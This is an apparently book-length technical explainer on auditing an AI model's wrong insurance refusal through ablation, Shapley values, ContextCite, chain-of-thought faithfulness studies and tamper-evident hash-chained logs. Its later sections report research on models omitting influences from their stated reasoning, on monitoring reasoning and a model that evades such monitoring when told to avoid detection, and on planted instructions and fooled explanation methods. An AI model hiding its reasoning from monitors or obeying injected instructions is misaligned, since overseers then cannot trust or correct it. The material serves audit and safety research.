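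A correct citation is useful to a customer even if the model did not rely on it, because she can read the cited clause and check whether it supports the statement in the letter. But the citation doesn't explain why the model made that statement.

An engineer who wants to prevent the next wrong letter does need that explanation. If the model's refusal came from its training data, then after passage B is deleted, the model might just cite another passage for the same exclusion. To find out, the engineer has to remove B and run the call again. Methods such as ContextCite do this systematically for every part of the context.

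## Changing the inputs to find what influenced the answer

To test whether passage B influenced the refusal, an engineer deletes B from the saved context, leaves everything else unchanged and sends the result to the same version of the model. This is called an *ablation*. She should not delete B from the document index and search again, because the search might return a fourth passage in its place, and the new run would then differ from the old one in two ways. That experiment is also worth doing, but it tests whether the planned repair works.

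### Repeating both versions

If the engineer runs each version only once, any difference between the outputs could come from the model's randomness alone (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*). The engineer therefore has to run both versions many times and compare the rates.

Suppose she runs each version 20 times with fresh random draws. With A, B and C in the context, 18 of the 20 letters refuse the claim. Without B, only one does. Twenty runs give only an estimate of the true rate, so she also calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such experiments. The Wilson interval works well for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100 per cent. For a refusal rate p in n runs, with z = 1.96, its limits are

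(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

This gives about 70 to 97 per cent with B and 1 to 24 per cent without it. The ranges are far apart, so B clearly influenced the outcome.

She can check this with a *permutation test*. She pools the 40 letters, 19 of which are refusals, and deals them at random into two piles of 20. If B made no difference, the real split should look like a typical random split. But a random deal would put at least 18 of the 19 refusals in the first pile only about three times in a hundred million.

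Rauba and colleagues use permutation tests for free text, where there may be no simple outcome to count. Their software turns each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scores the similarity of pairs of outputs. It compares the similarities among outputs from the original input with those between outputs from the original and altered inputs, and shuffles the outputs to see how large a gap chance would produce. This works for any model that a tester can query repeatedly. A negative result means only that this measure of similarity detected no shift. Rauba and colleagues also found changes harder to detect in longer contexts.

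Twenty runs are enough to detect only large effects. Suppose that removing A instead of B raises the true refusal rate from 90 to 95 per cent. An engineer who compared one run of each version would see different outcomes about one time in seven, and in most of those cases would conclude that removing A had caused the refusal. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, she would need more than 400 runs of each version.

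Testing many changes makes a false alarm more likely. If an investigator tries ten changes that have no effect, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm on each, she has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted risk by the number of tests, which gives 0.5 per cent each, but she then needs more runs to detect the same effect.

### When passages overlap

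*Leave-one-out* testing, which removes one item at a time from the full context, can mislead when passages overlap. If the search had returned two copies of the old wording, deleting either one would have left the other in the context. The refusal rate would hardly have changed, and the engineer might have concluded that neither copy mattered.

Leave-one-out gives too little credit to sources with the same evidence, as Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) note in *MaxShapley*, a paper on how AI search services could pay the publishers they draw on. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents, where a clone can do the work of any agent that the tester removes. Leave-one-out can also assign the wrong credit when there are no clones. In one case from that paper, a reference method gave two agents 3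 and 11 points of credit, and leave-one-out gave them 0 and 8.

To avoid this, the engineer can test every combination of passages. Three passages make eight combinations, so 20 runs of each take 160 model calls. Suppose she gets these results:

| Passages in the context | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

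With no passages, the model refuses the claim about a third of the time, so its training gave it some tendency to refuse. Passage A almost eliminates refusals when B is absent but makes little difference when B is present. Leave-one-out would show a change of only −0.05 for A, because it removes A only when B is present.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves among its members, takes every combination of passages into account. To compute it, we start with no passages, add them one at a time, and record how much each changes the refusal rate. We repeat this for every possible order and average the results for each passage. The value of passage i is the average of U(P ∪ {i}) − U(P) over all orders, where P is the set of passages added before i and U is the refusal rate for a given set of passages.

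| Order of adding | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −0.30 | +0.85 | 0 |
| A, C, B | −0.30 | +0.85 | 0 |
| B, A, C | −0.05 | +0.60 | 0 |
| B, C, A | −0.05 | +0.60 | 0 |
| C, A, B | −0.30 | +0.85 | 0 |
| C, B, A | −0.05 | +0.60 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−0.175** | **+0.725** | **0** |

The Shapley values add up to 0.55, the difference between the refusal rate with all three passages (0.90) and with none (0.35). The leave-one-out scores add up to 0.80, which is 0.25 too high. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four of the conditions that Patel and colleagues list: the values add up to the whole effect, interchangeable items get equal values, an item that never changes anything gets zero, and if two measures are added, each item's value for the sum is the sum of its values for the two measures.

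With 20 runs of each combination, each Shapley value here has a margin of error of about 0.1, so passage C could still have a small effect.

If the search had returned a second copy of B that added nothing to the first, each copy would have a value of about +0.34. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) presents this as an advantage because it would discourage duplicates if authors were paid by Shapley value, as the paper proposes. But it can mislead an engineer, because if the search returned ten copies of the old wording, each would look unimportant. Removing all the copies together, as if they were one passage, avoids this problem. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) likewise warns that it is unrealistic to treat retrieved documents as independent, because documents found for the same question tend to overlap.

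The number of combinations doubles with each added passage. Ten passages make 1,024 combinations, which require more than 20,000 model calls at 20 runs each. Testers can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which passages can be added, but each new combination still needs its own model calls.

### Fitting a simple model to random removals

It takes less computation to try a limited number of altered inputs and fit a simple formula to the results. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, made this approach popular for classifiers. As Fleisher (2022) describes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, the software makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by greying out parts of a photograph or changing the salary in a loan application. It has the model classify each copy, then fits a linear formula to the answers, giving more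 weight to copies that are closer to the original. This formula is a *local surrogate*, which imitates the model only for inputs similar to the original. Its largest coefficients show which features mattered most.

In one well-known case, a classifier could tell wolves from huskies in photographs. LIME showed that it relied on the snow in the background, so it would have failed on a wolf in a summer field.

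SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, connects this approach with Shapley values. Its KernelSHAP version tries a sample of combinations and fits a linear formula to the results, weighting each combination so that the formula's coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted the idea to language models, whose contexts may contain hundreds of sentences. Their method has five steps:

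1. Choose a statement in the model's answer.
2. Build a context from a random selection of the original sentences, with each sentence equally likely to be in or out.
3. Have the model calculate the probability p of producing the original statement from that context.
4. Convert p to log(p/(1−p)), called the logit, which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear formula better.
5. After enough random contexts, fit the formula b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d to these numbers, where each v is 1 if a sentence was present and 0 if it was absent.

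The weights w are the sentences' influence scores. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. This is reasonable because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it reduces the number of contexts needed. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the source text had 98 sentences, so leave-one-out would have needed 98 contexts. With LASSO, 32 random contexts were enough, and two sentences accounted for most of the effect.

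In step 3 the model does not write new answers, so the engineer needs only one calculation per context instead of 20 runs. But she needs the model's probability for a statement she chooses, which an interface that returns only text cannot provide. The probability is also specific to the statement's exact wording, so if removing a passage led the model to refuse the claim in different words, the passage would get a high score even though the decision had not changed. The engineer could detect this by running the model repeatedly without the highest-scoring passages.

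Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three sets of questions and news summaries. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the original statement fell. With 32 random contexts, ContextCite consistently matched or outperformed leave-one-out, text similarity and two methods that look inside the model. One of these used *attention weights*, the numbers that determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. This method came close to ContextCite on Llama but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so attention weights alone are not reliable, even for someone with white-box access.

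ContextCite was also good at finding planted instructions. When the researchers hid hostile commands in the context and the model followed them, the method ranked them as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time. To check whether the context supported an answer, the researchers gave the model only the sentences that had most influenced that answer and asked whether it followed from them. The model judged its own answers substantially better this way than with the whole context.

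A linear formula works best when each passage has the same effect regardless of what else is present, but the effect of the insurer's passage A depends on whether B is present. On the logit scale, adding A lowers the tendency to refuse by about 2.3 when B is absent but only 0.75 when B is present. A linear formula has a single weight for A, so it would give a figure of about 1.5, which is wrong in both situations.

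In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) object that surrogate methods have no formal guarantee of accuracy for modern models and can fail when pieces of the context interact. Their algorithm estimates every leave-one-out result to within a chosen error ε, and the number of evaluations it needs grows with √log(1/ε)/ε but not with the length of the context. They also prove that no algorithm within their framework can do fundamentally better. The guarantee assumes *stability*, which roughly means that the effects of combinations shrink quickly as the combinations get larger. Experiments with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, were consistent with this assumption. The algorithm needs access to the model's internal calculation. Because it estimates leave-one-out results, it would also still miss the influence of duplicate passages.

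### The smallest change that alters the outcome

In ablation, the engineer tests a part of the input that she already suspects influenced the answer. A *counterfactual explanation*, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017, instead identifies a small change to the input that would have led to a different outcome. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that she would have got the loan if her income had been slightly higher. To find such a change, a program searches for the input x′ closest to the original x for which the model gives the desired result. The applicant can use the explanation without knowing anything about the model.

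A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the engineer first has to decide what counts as a different result, such as a refusal rate below 50 per cent. Several small changes to the insurer's context might produce that result, such as deleting B, marking it "withdrawn", or adding an instruction to use only the wording in force on the policy's start date. If all three work, each gives a true explanation, and she should choose the one the reader can act on.

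The customer can't make any of these changes. Perhaps the model would have approved the claim if she had phrased her question differently, but telling her so would blame her for the insurer's mistake. A good counterfactual explanation for her would be about the facts that should decide the claim, and those facts meant she was covered.

### Tests over many cases

To find out whether the model generally follows outdated text, the insurer needs more than experiments on one letter. It needs a *behavioural test suite*, a collection of cases with changes whose correct effect is known in advance. Changing the customer's name or rephrasing her question without altering its meaning should make no difference. Moving her policy's start date to before the new wording took effect should turn an approval into a refusal, because the old wording would then apply.

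Rauba and colleagues ran a test of this kind on invented patients at risk of heart disease. They changed details that should affect a model's recommendations under the British NICE guidelines, such as cholesterol or diabetes status, and details that should not, such as the patient's name. The best model depended on how many false alarms the user would accept. Phi-3 detected more of the relevant changes than any other model when the limit was 1 per cent, and Mistral-7B detected the most when it was 5 per cent.

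In another test, Rauba and colleagues told models to adopt a role before answering a health question. GPT-4's answers shifted detectably when it was told to act as a comedian but not as a doctor. Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model, showed the opposite pattern. The researchers describe their paper as mainly conceptual and call for stronger empirical evidence.

A detectable shift in wording may not mean a different decision, so the insurer should also count the decisions and compare them case by case. If changing the name turned five approvals into refusals and five refusals into approvals, the overall refusal rate would stay the same even though ten customers got different decisions. Some decisions would change by chance anyway, so the insurer should run each unaltered case twice to see how many.

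A test suite can also show which features of a passage make the model follow it. The engineer could collect 100 pairs of old and new wordings and vary them in controlled ways, such as putting the current wording first, rewriting it to resemble the customer's question, or printing the validity dates at the top of each document. If the printed dates prevent most wrong refusals, the insurer has a fix that also protects against outdated documents it has not yet found. The engineer could then predict the model's behaviour in similar cases, though she still would not know what happens inside it.

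### When the model is available only through an interface

Repeated ablation needs only the model's input and output text, so it works with a model accessed through an API. Its main drawback is that it requires many calls, and researchers have tried several ways to reduce the number.

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) works with commercial interfaces that return probabilities for individual tokens. It treats attribution as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to decide which slot machines to keep playing while still learning how well each one pays. The method uses a fixed number of model calls and concentrates them on the segments of the context that look most informative so far.

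*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only text. Rezaee and colleagues collect many prompts and responses from the target model and train a second network to score how well the sentences of a prompt and a response fit together. They use that network to train a third, which picks out the prompt sentences that seem to have influenced a chosen sentence of the response. After training, the third network can analyse a response without calling the target model. They describe the method as observational, which means its results can suggest causes but don't establish them.

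MaxShapley avoids repeated calls to the original model by having a language model split the answer into key points and rate how well each source supports each point. The software then calculates exact Shapley values from these ratings. For each point, it treats a source rated 0.9 as covering the scale from 0 to 0.9, and divides every stretch of the scale equally among the sources that cover it. If the only other source is rated 0.3, the two share the first 0.3 and the stronger source keeps the remaining 0.6, so the stronger source receives 0.75 and the weaker one 0.15. On one set of questions, MaxShapley agreed closely with human judgements of which sources were relevant (0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1) and used 5.4 per cent of the tokens that a full Shapley calculation needed. KernelSHAP needed 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality.

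This may be a reasonable way to pay publishers, but it doesn't measure influence. A source the model ignored can receive credit because it supports the answer. In the refused claim, MaxShapley could not show that A made a refusal less likely, because its scores are never negative. Of these methods, only those that run the model on altered inputs can show that B changed the outcome.

### Weak points

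Altered inputs can be unnatural. If the software removes random sentences, the context may contain an exception to a rule that is no longer there, and the model may react to the incoherent text instead of the missing information. Rezaee and colleagues acknowledge that hiding parts of a prompt gives their networks inputs unlike their training data. They suggest sending some shortened prompts to the target model during training and learning from its responses. This is less of a problem when the insurer removes whole passages, since it is normal for a search to return two passages. The engineer could also replace B with an irrelevant passage of the same length. If the refusal rate falls just as far, she can rule out the shorter context as the cause.

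Fleisher cites work by Slack and colleagues (2020) showing that unnatural inputs also let someone deliberately mislead some explanation methods. A dishonest vendor could build a system that recognizes the odd inputs a method such as LIME produces and gives unbiased results for them, while discriminating against real applicants. The surrogate would then accurately imitate the unbiased results and miss the discrimination. Auditors can reduce this risk by using altered inputs that look like ordinary cases, such as a normal application with only the name changed.

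Methods can also disagree when used honestly. Krishna and colleagues reported in 2022 that LIME and SHAP sometimes rank different features as the most important for the same decision. This is partly because different methods measure different things. For passage B, leave-one-out gives +0.85 and the Shapley value is +0.725, and both are correct by their own definitions. An explanation should therefore include the comparison behind it, such as "without this passage, the refusal rate fell from 90 to 5 per cent".

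The insurer could do this for a disputed refusal, but it would cost too much to do for every letter. At 5,000 tokens per context, the 160 calls behind the Shapley values would process 800,000 tokens. Records of how data flowed through the system can narrow the choice of what to remove. Wang and colleagues call a link between a source and a claim a "candidate" if content may have passed from the source to the claim but nobody has established whether the source supports or invalidates it. An engineer could test the sources with candidate links first.

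### Whether an imitation can explain

Rudin's objection to explaining a black box with a simpler imitation applies to LIME, SHAP and ContextCite. Babic and colleagues (2021) raise a similar objection about medical AI. They call the apparent benefit of such explanations "fool's gold" because people believe they understand a system when they have only been given a rationalization of its output.

Fleisher accepts that a surrogate works differently from the original model and imitates it imperfectly. He denies that it therefore probably provides little understanding, because scientific models often have the same faults. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas molecules take up almost no space and do not attract each other, but it still gives students a real understanding of how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Biologists explain why vampire bats share food with a model in which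 the population is infinite and reproduces without sex.

In Fleisher's view, such falsehoods can help in three ways, and so can LIME's. They make a model simple enough to grasp. They can mark what does not matter, as LIME does when it greys out the irrelevant parts of a picture. They can also leave out real causes so that people can focus on the ones they care about. For example, LIME ignores large changes, which suits a loan applicant who wants to know which small changes would help her.

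The comparison is weak in one respect, because physicists know fairly well when the ideal gas law stops working, but a surrogate's user may not know when the surrogate does. Fleisher replies that people should judge surrogates as they judge other scientific models, by how well they fit the evidence and predict new results. He admits that many surrogates now in use may not meet this standard, given the disagreements between methods and the work of Slack and colleagues. His defence shows only that surrogates can explain, so people still need evidence for trusting each one.

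Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite this way, using its scores to predict the effects of new random removals and comparing the predictions with the actual effects. Random removal also avoids the problem of correlated factors that Rudin found in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. Because software chooses at random whether to include each sentence, no two sentences consistently appear together, so researchers can separate their effects.

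Fleisher himself sets a stricter standard for reasons given to people who have lost a loan, a job or their freedom. The stated reason must be what drove the decision, and the person must be able to understand it. A surrogate's score for passage B would be weak evidence that the passage drove the decision, because the surrogate's formula is known to be partly wrong. The insurer can instead use ContextCite or a similar method to search hundreds of sentences for the passage that likely influenced the answer, then remove that passage and run the original model 20 times. The charge of rationalization doesn't apply to that result, because it comes from the original model.

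## What the model's stated reasoning shows

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the insurer saved that text, the engineer could read it before spending 160 model calls on the refused claim. Suppose it includes the line "I checked the policy's start date, and passage B applies." This seems to explain why the model followed B, which no log could show.

A model's stated reasoning is generated text and may not match the network's calculation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Lindsey and colleagues could compare the two, by examining the inside of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and other parts did ordinary addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits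 and carrying the one, but didn't mention the lookup table.

### Why the written steps can matter

Written reasoning can still affect the answer, because the model reads each token before producing the next. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why hard tasks depend on it. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which the calculation for each token passes through a fixed series of layers and cannot return to an earlier one. To use a late layer's result in an early layer, the model has to write it down and read it back when computing a later token. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform must therefore go through the text, which acts as working memory.

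On easier tasks, the model may write out steps only because training made it likely to. According to *Think Fast*, a 2026 study of what models can do without written reasoning, the best models can reliably follow data through five or six linked steps. Deciding the refused claim takes about three: find the start date, work out which wording was in force, and see whether it covers burst pipes. The model may therefore have settled on a refusal before it wrote any reasoning.

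Some evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained simple classifiers on a model's internal state before it had written anything. The classifiers predicted whether the model would use a planted hint, and they were as accurate as another language model that had read the full reasoning.

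### Planting a hint

The most common test of stated reasoning uses planted hints. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In an early version from 2023, Turpin and colleagues prompted models with example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 36 per cent. Barez and colleagues report that the models' explanations never mentioned the ordering.

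In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested newer models by planting six kinds of hint in questions from two standard knowledge tests, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so more detailed reasoning isn't necessarily more complete.

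Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights and found 10,276 cases in which the answer switched to the hinted one. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent for individual models. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was 79.4 per cent when the hint supposedly came from unauthorized access to the answer key, 53.9 per cent when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5 per cent when it was an answer the model had supposedly given before.

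DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this test, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that the difference may be due to more explicit hints, a more generous judge and changes to the model. A second way of classifying the same texts raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. These figures show that omissions are common, but the insurer can't use them to work out how often its own model leaves something out.

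The insurer's outdated passage came from a search, not from the customer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether the source of information makes a difference. They gave 15 models questions on matters of opinion, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, along with clues to the user's views. The same clues appeared either in the user's message or in a tool call's result. The researchers counted how often the answer matched the user's views but the reasoning didn't mention deciding to tailor it. In all 15 models, this happened more often with tool results, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

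Instructing the models to name their sources and state how each had shaped the answer did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often omitted clues in the user's message. The insurer would need its own test to find out whether its model treats retrieved passages the same way, because a policy document is different from a user's political views.

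### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Researchers can also change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues truncated the reasoning of Claude models, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it. Young reports that the effect on the answer varied substantially by task.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cut off the model's stated reasoning at a point where the model seemed to have committed to an answer. On several tasks with simple answers, the remaining steps were mostly padding. The test found no such effect on harder mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, this suggests that the model was still working out the answer.

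A model may repair reasoning that has been altered, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the reasoning was irrelevant. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), inserting random text often made the rest of the reasoning more than 50 per cent longer, though the final answers could still be accurate. Models sometimes correct an error without writing the correction down. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step, so anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

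The two kinds of test can give conflicting results for the same text. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one. The reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers, although it did not mention the hint. They argue that such texts may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any account short enough to read has to leave something out.

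They support this by sampling repeatedly. With 16 attempts at each question, one small model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once. The chance stayed below 50 per cent for two other models, and extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or visual marks. Even the 90 per cent figure is not very reassuring, because a model would reach about that figure over 16 independent attempts with only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint in each, and the insurer has only the one text that came with the letter.

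### Omissions when the steps are necessary

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a model's stated reasoning can leave out important influences on its answer, even when the model cannot do the task without reasoning. Some had hoped that reasoning would be more reliable on such tasks, because the model could not have chosen its answer first and made up the reasons afterwards.

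In one experiment, a small model, Qwen3-8B, diagnosed thyroid conditions from patient records. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning. They then removed one detail from the record, such as the patient's sex, and sampled the model's answers up to 2,000 times with and without that detail.

If the model answers correctly at a rate p₁ with a given detail in the prompt and p₀ without it, the detail must have influenced at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the correct answers. For example, if accuracy falls from 50 to 40 per cent without the detail, the detail influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of correct answers, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 per cent. The stated reasoning almost never presented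 either as a factor.

These details had most of their influence while the model was writing its reasoning, rather than at the end. Bürger and colleagues tested this by adding each detail at the point where the model had settled on an answer, while keeping the earlier reasoning fixed. This produced only about 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine field.

The largest model tested had 31 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. The method also cannot show whether a detail influenced a particular answer. But the result matters for detecting discrimination. If a customer's name or postcode made refusals more likely, a claims manager could read thousands of reasoning texts without finding a sign of it. A behavioural test that changes only the name or postcode could detect the effect.

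### A fragile way to monitor models

Stated reasoning can be useful without being a full explanation. *Monitorability* here means how accurately a person or program can predict a chosen property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating on a test, by reading its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two aspects of monitorability: legibility, or how easily a reader can follow the text, and coverage, or how much of the necessary reasoning the text contains.

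Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommend monitoring a model's stated reasoning as one safety measure among several. Models that misbehave often write down what they are doing. The researchers give the example "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A program that reads such a line in time can block the transfer.

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile because changes in how models are trained or designed could remove it. Rewarding a model only for correct answers may let its reasoning drift away from readable English. Rewarding it for reasoning that looks acceptable may make the text a less faithful guide to how the model reaches its decisions. New kinds of network might do long calculations internally and not need to write anything. Korbak and colleagues therefore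 want developers to measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

Barez and colleagues object to treating a model's written reasoning as an explanation. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation: each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must really depend on the steps, the text must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning. It classified 21.7 per cent of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, as relying on that reasoning to account for how the model worked.

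The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers. Korbak and colleagues accept that the stated reasoning is incomplete, and Barez and colleagues support using it for monitoring. The objection to relying on it is stronger when someone disputes a single decision. A monitor can be worth running if it catches only some misconduct, but a customer given a false reason for being refused isn't helped by accurate reasoning in other cases.

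Reading the reasoning may also add little to what a monitor can tell from the answer. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna judge whether answers had been tailored to a user's views. Given the context, answer and reasoning, it scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The reasoning added only 0.01 to 0.02 to the score when the clues to the user's views were in the user's message, and nothing detectable when they were in a tool result.

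In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model is harder to monitor through its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

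OpenAI bases these findings largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. In its other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still describes preserving monitorability as a core research goal, but says that auditors also need methods that don't depend on the model's reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote the 2025 paper that called such monitoring fragile.

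### Full text, summary or nothing

A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can save all of the model's reasoning. With a rented model, the provider decides whether to return the full reasoning, a summary or only the answer. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with its full reasoning visible.

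Users who see only a model's answer miss most mentions of what influenced it. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

A summary of the model's reasoning is one step further from the model's calculation than the reasoning itself. It may leave out the only line that mentions passage B, or hide a sudden change from 16 to 13. An engineer with only a summary can still remove B and rerun the whole call, because the model writes new reasoning each time, but she can't cut or edit the original reasoning to see whether the answer depended on it.

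Korbak and colleagues warn that showing users a model's full reasoning might put developers under pressure to train models to write reasoning that looks safe, which could make it less informative. They don't recommend for or against showing it. A provider could avoid some of this pressure by giving the full text only to auditors.

### Testing what the reasoning claims

The insurer should save whatever reasoning it receives, label it as the model's own account, and note whether it is the full text or a summary. The engineer can then check each part of the model's statement, "I checked the policy's start date, and passage B applies." The policy record and the dates of the two wordings show that passage B did not apply. The trace shows that the start date was in the context, but not whether the model used it.

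To test that, she can change the start date in the saved context to one before the new wording came into force, then run both versions repeatedly. If the model refuses about 90 per cent of the time with either date, the date had little influence on the decision, even if the reasoning cited it. She can test the other half of the line by removing B. If the search had returned ten passages and the reasoning mentioned only B, starting with B might save her hundreds of calls. If removing it made no difference, she would still have to test the other nine, because a passage can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

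## Showing that the record has not been altered

Every test of the refused claim so far relies on files the insurer keeps, and the insurer has an interest in the result. Suppose the customer goes to court, and an employee changes the start date of the customer's policy in the saved records to a day before the new wording came into force. Passage B would then seem the right wording, and the refusal would look correct. Replaying the call wouldn't expose the change, because the model would probably refuse the claim again.

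Dehghantanha and Homayoun separate forensic evidence from ordinary debugging data because evidence has to withstand challenges in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. A log that its holder can edit is weak evidence even if nobody has changed it, because the holder can't prove it is unaltered.

A record needs four properties to withstand such a challenge. It is *unchanged* if nobody has edited, removed or reordered entries since the software wrote them. It is *complete* if every step has an entry. It is *truthful* if the entries were correct when the software wrote them. It is *tied to the model* if someone can show which model produced the output. Cryptography makes it easy to show that a record is unchanged, but the other properties take more work.

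### Chaining the entries

A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a short code, its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. For a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a *hash chain*, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's own text and the previous hash:

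h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is the record of step i, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two texts end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The table applies the formula to the five steps of the refused claim. Its four-character hashes are invented, and real SHA-256 hashes have 64 characters.

| i | Record r_i | Original h_i | h_i recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The search returned A, B and C | 4c1e | 4c1e |
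| 2 | The lookup returned the start date (**edited**) | 9a07 | d35b |
| 3 | The model drafted a refusal citing B | e2f8 | 0b96 |
| 4 | The phrase check passed | 71bd | c84a |
| 5 | The software sent the letter | 3d60 | 5ef1 |

If the employee changes the date in record 2 but doesn't change the hashes, anyone who recalculates h₂ gets d35b instead of the 9a07 in the log. If he replaces h₂ too, h₃ no longer matches, because the software calculated it from 9a07. To hide the edit, he has to recalculate h₂ through h₅.

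A program can do that in a fraction of a second, and the new chain is as consistent as the old one. Only someone who kept the original final hash, 3d60, can tell that the chain has changed.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes and tests a system of this kind for AI agents. The system writes records in a strict binary format, because common text formats allow the same content to be written in several ways, each with a different hash. The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. With the chain alone, their checker found edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed those at the last entry, because each entry's hash was stored only in the entry after it.

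### Proving that one record belongs

A chain is inconvenient for the customer. To check the record of her refusal against the day's final hash, she would need every later entry from that day, including those about other customers.

A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The software hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing until one hash, the *root*, remains. For four records with hashes a, b, c and d, the root is H(H(a‖b) ‖ H(c‖d)). To show that the record with hash c is included, the insurer supplies the record, d and H(a‖b). The customer hashes the record, combines the result with the other two hashes in the same order as in the formula, and compares the final hash with the root.

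Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to this proof. For 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, the customer needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, and sees none of the other customers' records. Adding a tree for every 100 entries also let Bindschaedler and colleagues detect changes to the last entry.

### Giving the hash to someone else

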